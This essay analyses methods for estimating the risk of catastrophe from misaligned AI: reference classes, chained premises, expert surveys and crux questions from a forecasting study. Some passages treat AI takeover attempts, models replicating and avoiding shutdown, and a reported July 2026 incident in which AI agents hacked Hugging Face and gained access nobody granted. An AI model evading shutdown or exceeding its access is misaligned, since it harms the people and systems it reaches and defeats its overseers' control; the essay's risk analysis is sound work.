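Critics reply that refusing to give a number still implies one. If a rule would cost $50 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe whose damage a government values at $100 trillion, the rule pays for itself when the risk is above 0.1%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower. Words such as "negligible" also imply a probability, though a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the 15% estimate from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was about a thousand times too high to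 count as techno-optimism. That puts their threshold for optimism near 0.015%, about half the figure derived from humanity's 3,000 centuries of survival.

A reader's comment under the essay argues that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's other claim, that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary or would make things worse. Policies should then make sense whether the risk is high or negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify it. That is a defensible principle about government, but it doesn't show that the risk is low.

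#### Combining weak classes

Forecasters can also use several poor reference classes at once instead of looking for a perfect one. One concerned participant in the 2023 study argued that when these classes conflict, forecasters should at least doubt very confident starting points.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% weight to human survival as the right guide, which implies a 0.03% risk, and a 10% weight to the fate of the largest plant-eaters, which implies 81%. The combined estimate is 0.9 × 0.03% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 8%. To stay below 1%, the forecaster would have to give the animal comparison a weight below about 1.2%. Many sceptics would say it deserves less than that, or that people would do much better than ground sloths even if AI does resemble the arrival of humans.

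The method of averaging also matters. A weighted geometric mean of the same two figures is 0.07%, more than 100 times lower. Combining classes therefore still requires the judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise, but it forces forecasters to state their weights, which others can challenge.

Their objection is also weaker for the conditional estimate than for the total risk. Animal extinctions offer some evidence about what a much more capable species does to others, which is closer to the question that remains once a misaligned system is in use. They offer no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI, which the total risk also depends on.

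### Estimates from imagined disasters

If history has no suitable cases, analysts could try to construct careful hypothetical ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining scenario writing with insurance underwriting, in which specialists estimate how often a loss will occur and how large it will be. The proposal is partly a response to the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. The paper argues that with AI, analysts can't list all the events that need probabilities.

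One model for estimating the cost of an unprecedented catastrophe is an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. One version describes a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of explosive, a stated amount of radioactive caesium and a wind from the southwest. Insurers have to estimate how much the attack would cost them, although nothing like it has happened.

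For AI, one group would write a similarly detailed scenario. A separate group of underwriters would estimate its probability and cost, an agency would combine these estimates with data on real events, and the process would repeat with a new scenario. Carpenter and colleagues keep the groups separate so that the underwriters can be sceptical of a frightening scenario and give it a low probability if it deserves one.

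Their mathematics shows how an analyst who relies on history can underestimate risk. If the underwriters expect a scenario to happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion, its expected cost is $2 billion a year. An analyst who never writes scenarios, and has only a 25% chance of thinking of this one, will underestimate that cost by an average of $1.5 billion a year. This assumes that the underwriters' figures are right, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined disaster provides no way to check them.

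The Atlanta exercise also covers the easier half of the job, since insurers mainly estimate their losses if the bomb goes off. An estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI needs the probability, and underwriters asked for one would face the same choice of comparison: coups, the extinction of the mammoths, or 3,000 centuries without such a catastrophe. The approach could still help by replacing one vague question with many specific ones and by showing which details the underwriters disagree about.

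Carpenter and colleagues also note that their simplest model treats disasters as independent, although one successful attack may lead to others, and that scenario writers may keep returning to familiar dangers. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, because a misaligned AI might learn which ones its overseers have prepared for and do something else. They propose the procedure without having used it to estimate any AI risk, and say that trying it is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

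## How multiplying uncertain stages widens the gap

Two people who disagree moderately about each stage of a catastrophe can end up with very different estimates, because multiplying the stages also multiplies the disagreements. Suppose one person assigns 60% to each of three stages (high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe) and another assigns 20% to each. They differ by a factor of three at every stage, but their estimates of catastrophe given misaligned AI are 21.6% and 0.8%, a factor of 27 apart.

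### How disagreements add up

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

log(p₁ × p₂ × p₃) = log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃

On a base-10 logarithmic scale, estimates that differ by an order of magnitude are 1 apart, and estimates that differ by a factor of three are about 0.477 apart. If two experts differ by a factor of three at each of three stages, always in the same direction, their final estimates are about 1.43 apart, a factor of 27.

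If people lean different ways at different stages, some of the differences cancel. Call the typical difference at each stage s, and the number of stages n. If the differences are independent, the typical total is s × √n. If each person leans the same way at every stage, it is s × n. A correlation r between stages, where 0 means independent and 1 means always leaning the same way, covers the cases in between:

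total spread = s × √(n + n(n − 1)r)

With a typical factor of three at each stage, the totals are:

| Stages | Independent (r = 0) | Partly shared (r = 0.5) | Same lean throughout (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| 6 | 15 | about 150 | 729 |
| 10 | 32 | about 3,500 | 59,049 |

Even independent errors produce a wide spread if there are enough of them. titotal points out that multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to give a lognormal distribution, whose values can span many orders of magnitude.

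The reviewers of Carlsmith's report give a rough idea of which column is realistic. Nine gave definite figures for all three later premises, and the products of their figures typically differ from the group's average by a factor of 6.1. Given how much they disagreed on each premise, independent answers would have produced a factor of 5.4, and a consistent lean towards optimism or pessimism a factor of 11. The result looks close to independence, but mostly because of two people. Thorstad gave disempowerment 0.5%, and an anonymous reviewer gave high-impact failures 10% but disempowerment 90%. Among the other seven, the typical factor is 2.4, compared with 1.9 for independent answers and 2.8 for a consistent lean. So most of these reviewers were fairly consistent optimists or pessimists, though seven people are too few to generalise from.

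On the three later premises, which cover what happens after a misaligned deployment, Carlsmith's probabilities were higher than the final superforecaster panel's by factors of 2.6, 8 and 2.4, which multiply to about 50. Three disagreements of those sizes in random directions would typically produce a gap of about a factor of 12. His combined probability for the first three premises was about half the panel's, so the totals differ by a factor of only about 25, which is half the gap on the later premises.

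A single person's uncertainty behaves the same way. Carlsmith's total ranges from 1% to 40% if the probability of each of his six premises changes by a factor of only about 1.9. When he drew each probability at random from a range, the result narrowed a bit, but he warned that this method misses some of the correlations between premises.

### Why the panel's own numbers disagree

The superforecasters' final medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%:

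0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

Their stated total was 1%, about five times higher. One possible reason is that the product of the median estimates for each stage can differ from the median of the forecasters' totals. Suppose three forecasters give two stages 50% and 10%, 10% and 50%, and 10% and 10%. The median for each stage is 10%, and the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 5%, 5% and 1%, so their median is 5%.

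The product of the medians can also be higher than the median of the products. In September 2022 the medians for the last three premises multiplied to 3.1%, while the median of the forecasters' own products was just under 1%. Multiplying medians may therefore explain the difference between 0.2% and 1%, but only if the effect ran in the opposite direction from the first round.

People may also give a higher answer when they estimate the total directly than when they multiply the stages, like the sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues who admitted to "hedging up". They may dislike very small numbers, or reasonably suspect that their estimates for the separate stages are too low.

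### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky named this suspected error the multiple stage fallacy. It consists of breaking an event into many stages, giving each a middling probability, and trusting the small product. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination.

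Silver listed six stages: the early "free-for-all", heightened scrutiny, the first state contests, the narrowing of the field, the collection of delegates and an "endgame". He gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one, which makes the chance of surviving all six about 1.6% (0.5⁶). He thought the party would resist to the end. In the part of his article excerpted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), he wrote that Republicans would go to great lengths to avoid nominating someone they considered neither reliable nor electable.

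By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while betting markets implied 75%. According to Arbital, a low forecast may have been reasonable in August. The likelier error was to think that if Trump passed four stages, he would still have only a 50% chance of passing each of the last two.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that 10% of candidates like Trump are strong and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the other 90% are weak and pass each stage 40% of the time. An unknown candidate then has a 45% chance of passing the first stage, and using 45% for all six stages gives a 0.8% chance of passing them all. But weak candidates mostly drop out early, so a candidate who has passed four stages is 74% likely to be strong. That candidate has a 64% chance of passing the last two stages, compared with 20% if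 the chance at each were still 45%. The correct chance of passing all six is 5.7%, about seven times the 0.8% estimate.

Small errors at each stage can greatly change the result. Raising each of the six stages from 50% to 70% raises the product from about 2% to 12%. Fortune (2016) reports that Silver still gave Trump only a 12% or 13% chance in early January 2016. In May, Silver wrote in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Trump's win doesn't prove that the original number was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. The March figures are better evidence because they test the later stages separately.

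Arbital adds two other problems. People tend to choose middling probabilities and avoid figures like 95%, so listing more stages gives a smaller product. Ten stages at 70% each multiply to less than 3%. People who want a small answer are also tempted to list more stages. Yudkowsky advises against using the technique at all and calls it "a doomed methodology".

In Carlsmith's chain, a forecaster who estimates the chance of disempowerment by imagining today's governments and companies facing a misaligned AI will give too low a figure. The estimate is conditional on misaligned AI having already been deployed and caused a trillion dollars of damage, which would suggest that institutions are careless or that the systems are unusually hard to stop.

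But the comparison with Trump is imperfect. Each stage he passed raised his chances of passing the next, whereas a trillion-dollar disaster would be evidence that the world's defences are weak and also a warning that could lead people to strengthen them. The chance of disempowerment after such a disaster might therefore be higher or lower than a forecaster would guess from today's conditions. The panel's 5% isn't necessarily an example of the fallacy, but it would be if the forecasters didn't consider what the disaster would reveal.

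### What merging the stages would hide

Multiplying the stage probabilities is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier stages have happened. The fallacy is in the estimates people multiply, so some forecasters recommend making those estimates more carefully instead of no longer splitting the problem into stages.

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger jefftk (2016) defended his model of cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, against Yudkowsky's criticism. He said he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he thought it unlikely that a future society would find it too expensive to run a simulation of him, because a society that had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed that people find it hard to imagine fully what they would have learned by a later stage. An early version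 of his model also had so many categories of "other" failure that they totalled 75%, which he later corrected.

He argued that two examples, Silver's forecast and his own model, are too few to show that the method usually fails. Businesses routinely estimate what share of the people who see an offer will buy by multiplying the share who continue at each step, and he said this works much better than guessing the final figure. The comparison is somewhat biased in the method's favour, because a business can measure each step many times and nobody can do that for disempowerment.

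Carlsmith warns that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many separate things have to happen. Someone asked only whether AI will take over the world may picture one vivid story and forget that it depends on several uncertain events. Some outcomes do require many steps, and finding a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better.

To check his answer, he rewrote the argument in other forms. A three-premise version again gave about 5%, and a version with the six premises reversed to describe things going well gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weaker than they look, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across the versions and says he was already used to thinking in six premises. A better test would give each version to people who hadn't seen the others.

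Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, had to decide how finely to divide scenarios such as AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and show where a defence would help most. But any list of specific ways to succeed will miss some, and experts may each picture a different mechanism for the same step, so their combined answers don't describe a coherent scenario. The researchers stop splitting when an expert could estimate each step, and keep a step whole if data exist for its overall result.

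### Counting the steps to survival

A catastrophe may need several things to go wrong, but survival may also need several things to go right. Nate Soares objected that Carlsmith's report treats the risk as conjunctive, meaning that every event in a list has to happen, when it may be more natural to treat it as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough. If humanity survives only by getting six things right, and each has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of survival is:

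0.9⁶ ≈ 53%

If survival requires six steps, and each has a 90% chance of success given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 47%, even though 90% sounds optimistic at every step. Framing matters even more for people who give middling answers. If they assign 50% to each of six steps, the risk is 1.6% when catastrophe requires all six and 98.4% when survival does.

Lifland, who reviewed the report in 2022, made a related complaint. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, in which good players think about "win conditions", positions from which they will probably win. He thinks people should similarly ask what kind of stable world would prevent dangerous systems from appearing at all. Carlsmith's list instead leads readers to ask whether a particular system or group of systems would disempower humanity. It is harder to answer whether the world will reach a state in which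 nobody deploys such a system.

Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt by a misaligned AI to take control has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, because it has to get past every defence. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. If whatever stops the first attempt would stop all the others, the chance remains 0.5%. Carlsmith's premises cover the combined effect of all misaligned systems, so a careful reader should already account for repeated attempts, but Lifland doubts that people do this well by intuition.

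Carlsmith replied that asking about a good outcome would bring in too much, including the misuse of well-behaved AI, mediocre futures and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland answered that people could ask which states are stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe without asking which are best. Lifland's own probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the risk from AI by any route at 35–40%.

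The survival framing can bias answers too. Its steps also depend on one another. A society that has managed the first three will probably be better than average at the fourth, so ignoring this leads to overestimating the risk. The list of steps needed for survival is also as easy to pad as a list of steps leading to catastrophe.

The chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it must add up to 100%, so forecasters can estimate both and check one against the other. The final superforecaster panel's estimates implied a 2% chance of catastrophe once a trillion dollars of damage had occurred. If recovery then required people to succeed at five steps, each step would need a 99.6% chance of success. A forecaster who finds that too optimistic should raise the 2%, while one who thinks people would have several ways to succeed at each step can keep it.

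### Other routes to the same end

A chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip one of its stages. Carlsmith notes that his product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or systems less capable than the ones he describes might seek power.

A formula in Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, keeps a place for the missing routes:

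P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is a permanent loss, such as extinction, irreversible collapse or disempowerment. C is a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps cause, and Q is the chance of avoiding every kind of permanent loss after C. The last term covers losses that happen without C, such as a gradual transfer of power to AI. Leaving it out means assuming it is zero. The formula only shows how the probabilities combine, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't put numbers into it.

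They also object to multiplying the factors that make an AI dangerous, such as capability, autonomy and access to outside systems. A single zero makes the whole product zero, even if harm could occur without that factor. For instance, an AI with no direct access to the outside world can still affect it through people who act on what it writes.

The missing term matters far more for low estimates than for high ones. Treat the trillion-dollar failure as C, and suppose that a misaligned AI that never causes one still has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe by a quieter route:

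| | Through a trillion-dollar failure | By a quieter route | Conditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 0.65 × 38% = 24.7% | 0.35 × 1% = 0.35% | 25.05% |
| Superforecasters, final | 0.25 × 2% = 0.5% | 0.75 × 1% = 0.75% | 1.25% |

The extra route hardly changes Carlsmith's estimate but more than doubles the panel's, which narrows the gap from about 50-fold to 20-fold. The 1% is invented, and a sceptic could call it far too high. But anyone who gives a conditional estimate of 0.5% must also believe that the routes outside their chain add almost nothing.

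Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a safety measure can raise a conditional estimate while making the world safer. If ten of 100 possible futures contain a catastrophe and two of those end in permanent loss, the risk of permanent loss given catastrophe is 20%. If a new safeguard prevents six of the eight recoverable catastrophes, four catastrophes remain, two of them permanent. The risk given catastrophe is now 50%, although fewer people are harmed and the overall chance of permanent loss is still 2%.

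### Giving each stage a range

Forecasters can also state how uncertain they are about each stage. A health economist did this in an essay for a contest in which the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, asked for arguments that might change its estimates of AI risk. The method came from a 2018 paper by Drexler, Anders Sandberg and Toby Ord about why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations.

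An economist surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. A computer then picked one respondent's answer at random for each stage, usually from different people, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Multiplying the survey's average answers gives a risk of 18.7%, but the geometric mean of the odds across the simulated results gives only 1.6%. A little over half of the simulated risks were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher.

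A low probability at one stage pulls the product down more than high probabilities at other stages can pull it up. If four stages are at 60% and the fifth is at 10%, the product is about 1.3%, and adding a sixth stage at 100% leaves it unchanged. The economist concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that there is a small chance we live in one where it is very high.

A smaller example shows what the simulation changes. Suppose there are three stages, and half of the experts give 10% to a stage while the other half give 90%:

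| Result after three stages | Answers mixed at random | Each expert's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| 0.9% | 3 in 8 | never |
| 8.1% | 3 in 8 | never |
| 72.9% | 1 in 8 | 1 in 2 |
| *Mean* | *12.5%* | *36.5%* |

Multiplying answers from different experts gives results below 1% half of the time, although the mean is 12.5%, the same as multiplying 50% three times. Uncertainty at each stage makes most of the results small and a few very large, but doesn't by itself lower the mean. Multiplying only answers from the same expert nearly triples the mean.

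The main objection to the economist's method is that real experts resemble the last column. A commenter imagined one person who gives 10% to each of six stages and another who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of only 2.6%, because most combinations include some answers from each person and so represent a set of views that neither holds. The economist accepted that this was probably the essay's greatest weakness but found only modest correlations in the survey. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the typical result from 1.6% to 2.3% and the mean from about 9.6% to 17.3%.

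Others objected to the 1.6% headline because a person deciding what to do needs the mean. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance the risk is 70% and a 60% chance it is 45% should act as though it is 55%. On that view, the essay's simulation supports a figure of 9.6%, about half the starting point. Much of that fall disappears if the simulation keeps each person's answers together. The economist thought either average was defensible and cared more about the whole distribution, because a foundation might prepare differently for a low-risk world and a high-risk one.

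Another objection to the chain of stages was that the same procedure, applied to a list of things that must go right, would make survival look unlikely. The economist tried a shorter, four-stage version and got fewer extremely low results, but the typical result hardly changed. All of these versions still assumed that every stage must occur.

The survey also suggests that uncertainty matters most at the step where people try to correct a misbehaving AI. Non-experts put the chance that people couldn't correct it at about one in two, while self-described experts put it at three in four, and this explained almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. In the simulation, the step to disempowerment was also among the best predictors of whether a world was high-risk or low-risk. The respondents were volunteers from communities already interested in AI risk, so their estimates are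 weak evidence about the views of experts in general, but Carlsmith's reviewers and the superforecasters also disagreed most about that step.

#### Keeping each expert's answers together

Murray and colleagues avoid the mixing problem in their method for modelling AI risks. For each step, they ask every expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They turn each set of answers into a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. Each round of the simulation picks one expert and draws the values for every step from that expert's distributions, so a pessimist's high estimates stay together. If the experts fall into two camps, the final distribution can have two peaks.

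Their method also handles shared causes and alternative routes. If an attacker's skill affects several steps, the model includes skill as a separate factor that influences all of them. If an attacker has several independent ways to succeed, with chances P₁, P₂ and so on, the chance that at least one works is:

1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

Two independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 9.75% chance that at least one succeeds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some dependencies. For instance, more attackers would probably try if attacks succeeded more often, but the model treats the number of attackers as independent of the success rate. It also leaves out routes that nobody listed, and it probably underestimates risks dominated by rare, extreme losses.

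The method has mainly been tested on cyberattacks, where experts have real incidents to learn from. In one check, a cybersecurity specialist reviewed 12 probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, and disputed all three. That is encouraging for cyberattacks, though the check involved only one person. The method is also meant to cover loss of control, but an expert on disempowerment would have no comparable record to help them spot a false number.

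### Differences near 0% and near 100%

Measuring disagreement in orders of magnitude makes differences between small probabilities look large and differences between large ones look small. Estimates of 0.0001% and 0.1% differ by a factor of 1,000, but by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Estimates of 50% and 99% differ by a factor of about two, but the first implies a chance of avoiding catastrophe 50 times as high.

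Odds treat the two ends alike. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 25% is 1 to 3 and 95% is 19 to 1. The table compares several conditional estimates in four ways:

| Estimates compared | Difference in percentage points | Ratio of catastrophe chances | Ratio of survival chances | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares (95%) and Carlsmith (25%) | 70 | 3.8 | 15 | 57 |
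| Carlsmith (25%) and final superforecasters (0.5%) | 24.5 | 50 | 1.3 | 66 |
| Final superforecasters (0.5%) and Thorstad (0.15%) | 0.35 | 3.3 | 1.004 | 3.3 |

Carlsmith's estimate is much closer to Soares's than to the superforecasters' in orders of magnitude, but much closer to the superforecasters' in percentage points. In odds, it is about equally far from both.

Percentage points matter most to a government deciding how much to spend on containing a misaligned AI. Odds are more useful for judging how much evidence it would take to get two people to agree, because evidence multiplies the odds. An observation that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move Carlsmith from 25% to 77%, and the superforecasters from 0.5% to about 5%. Measured in odds, persuading Carlsmith to agree with Soares would take almost as much evidence as persuading the superforecasters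 to agree with Carlsmith.

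## What evidence would change each side's estimate

If sceptics give low estimates because they haven't encountered the arguments for concern, reading those arguments might narrow the gap. A survey of AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives some support to that idea. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. He asked how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

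Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival and resources. It is the main reason to expect power-seeking, but 63% of survey respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated. The survey also asked about scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew that term, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

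Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with calling the risks overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. Causation could also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, and they could have produced part of the correlation.

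Field also ran an experiment that avoids the question of which came first. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts: a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older essay about dangerous technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Aschenbrenner (one of Carlsmith's reviewers), or a news article that didn't mention extinction. The 87 people who continued after the reading became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects.

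Five minutes of reading is a weak test. In the 2023 study of disagreement, sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the work. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to read a long series of essays on why this century may be decisive for AI, and arranged question sessions with AI risk experts. They also arranged about 35 moderated one-hour calls in which a sceptic and a concerned participant tried to summarise each other's views. Afterwards, the sceptics listed instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment among the best arguments for concern, but their median estimate had barely risen.

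Learning about an argument can affect a sceptic's thinking without changing their total estimate much. According to their notes, one sceptical participant raised their estimate of the risk posed by instrumental convergence to 4% after discussing it. But they later came to expect regulation to slow AI progress, and finished with a total of 2%, down from 3%.

The institute picked sceptics whose estimates in the 2022 tournament were below 1%, which may have excluded people who are easily persuaded by the arguments. So the study doesn't show that learning about AI risk never changes minds. Unfamiliarity with the arguments probably explains some of the doubt among AI researchers in general, but it can't explain a gap of more than 100-fold between people who can state each other's case.

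### Measuring how much an answer would matter

Arguments had not closed the gap, so participants and organisers in the 2023 study looked for events that might. They came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if the answer was "yes". The organisers then calculated the chance of catastrophe that each participant's estimates implied if the answer was "no".

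Value of information measures how much a person expects to learn from an answer. It depends on how far each answer would move the person's estimate and how likely they think that answer is. With U for the catastrophe and C for a "yes", the formula is:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new estimate p and an old one q:

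D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

One question is whether METR or a similar evaluator will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The table shows the answers of a sceptic and a concerned participant, whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
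|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

For Yael, D is 0.0066 after a "yes" and 0.0016 after a "no", using base-10 logarithms. The value of information is 0.315 × 0.0066 + 0.685 × 0.0016, or about 0.0032. That is about 1.4% of the 0.234 Yael would gain from being told for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. Blake expects to learn roughly 1/4,000 as much from the question, partly because Blake is already almost certain that there will be no catastrophe.

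Value of discrimination measures how much an answer would change the distance between two people. The study first combines their views on how likely a "yes" is by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2% for Blake and Yael. The expected gap is then:

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is one point less than today's gap. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the reduction on a logarithmic scale, which gives 5.35%.

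Yael does not expect to become less worried, because Yael's two possible estimates, weighted by Yael's own probabilities, average 22.9% again. Anyone with consistent estimates must likewise expect no change on average. The expected gap shrinks only because Blake thinks a "yes" is less likely than Yael does. If they agreed about the chance of a "yes", the expected gap in percentage points would stay the same. A question can therefore be expected to narrow the gap between two people only if they predict its answer differently.

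In a more extreme pair, Flint, a sceptic, gave evaluators a 1% chance of reaching this conclusion, and Riley, from the concerned group, gave them 55%. Learning whether the evaluators reached it would remove about 23% of the disagreement between Flint and Riley.

One sceptic raised their estimate tenfold because it was inconsistent with how they expected it to change. They thought there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. A forecaster who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have a higher estimate.

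### The best cruxes

The question about replication and shutdown would narrow the disagreement between the two groups more than any other question with a 2030 deadline. The organisers asked it twice, as a ten-minute forecast and as an hour-long one, and one of the two versions was the most effective for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. But it would close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

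The table compares it with some other questions, using group medians. The answers in a row can come from different people, so they aren't always exactly consistent.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptical | Catastrophe if yes / if no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes / if no: sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
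| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
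| Top superforecasters are at least 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

The two groups had none of their five most informative questions in common. Most of the concerned group's questions were about alignment and the people who study it. The sceptics' questions were about lethal technology, AI systems seeking power, and what superforecasters think.

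Each group mostly trusts its own experts, so the question that would widen the gap most is whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda, will halve their estimates. Riley, who started at 30%, would move to 15% if they did and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%, would not move in either case. Both think a "no" is much more likely, so the expected gap grows from 30 to about 33 percentage points. About 15 of the study's 37 questions would widen the gap on average, though some by a tiny amount.

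The concerned group's favourite questions would also be less useful for an estimate that assumes misaligned AI has been deployed. Solving alignment would make such a deployment less likely, but it would help less once one had happened. Evidence about lethal technology or AI evading shutdown would still matter then, because it bears on what the deployed system could do. The sceptics' cruxes are therefore more relevant to the conditional estimate, even though the concerned group expected to learn little from some of them.

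Some popular topics mattered very little. The median participant in each group expected to learn nothing from whether US economic growth would average 4% or more, whether AI would become a partisan issue, or whether scientists would publish at least four examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence. The result for the last question may reflect its wording. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said the answer depended entirely on who decided what counted.

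#### Why no single question does more

A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect it to change much, because if they saw more than a 10% chance of it rising above 1%, it would already have to be higher than 0.1%. The answers to questions settled by 2030 are also limited evidence, because most of the period up to 2100 comes after that.

Participants also disagreed about what some answers would mean. The question about growth asked whether world output would rise at least 15% above its previous peak in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe if it did, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their minds. Some thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

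Even the question about replication and shutdown had this problem. Some concerned participants thought a "yes" would be slightly reassuring because it would mean evaluators had found the danger in time. One sceptic pointed out that the models might have these abilities only weakly and might not use them to harm anyone.

The answers also varied with the time spent on them. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group put the chance of evaluators reaching this conclusion at 40%, and after an hour's, at 25%. Another question was about two AI-caused disasters, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing at least $10 billion of damage. The concerned group's median estimate if this happened was 37% after ten minutes and 17% after an hour, so the same event went from increasing their worry to reducing it.

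### The cruxes in late 2026

Most of the questions still have four years to run, but some events already bear on them. One question asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an unsolved problem from Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and an AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. A yes answer requires a panel to judge that AI supplied the key pieces.

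This was an extraordinary achievement, but neither group had expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The sceptics had given the achievement a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. The sceptics' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't. Someone who already expects AI to be highly capable but controllable has no reason to become much more worried when it demonstrates that capability.

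Another question was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed "power-seeking behavior". The study's list of such behaviour includes undirected hacking, so the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents appears to qualify. OpenAI later paused some of its training, but it is unclear whether that counts as trying to disable a system.

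Both groups' median estimates are about two-thirds higher if a panel decides that the answer is "yes" than if it decides "no", which leaves the concerned estimate around 150 times the sceptical one in either case.

The July attack is also relevant to the question about replication and shutdown, but it doesn't settle it. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, while a "yes" requires evaluators to conclude that leading models have all three abilities. An agent that can steal a password may not be able to keep copies of itself running while people try to shut them down.

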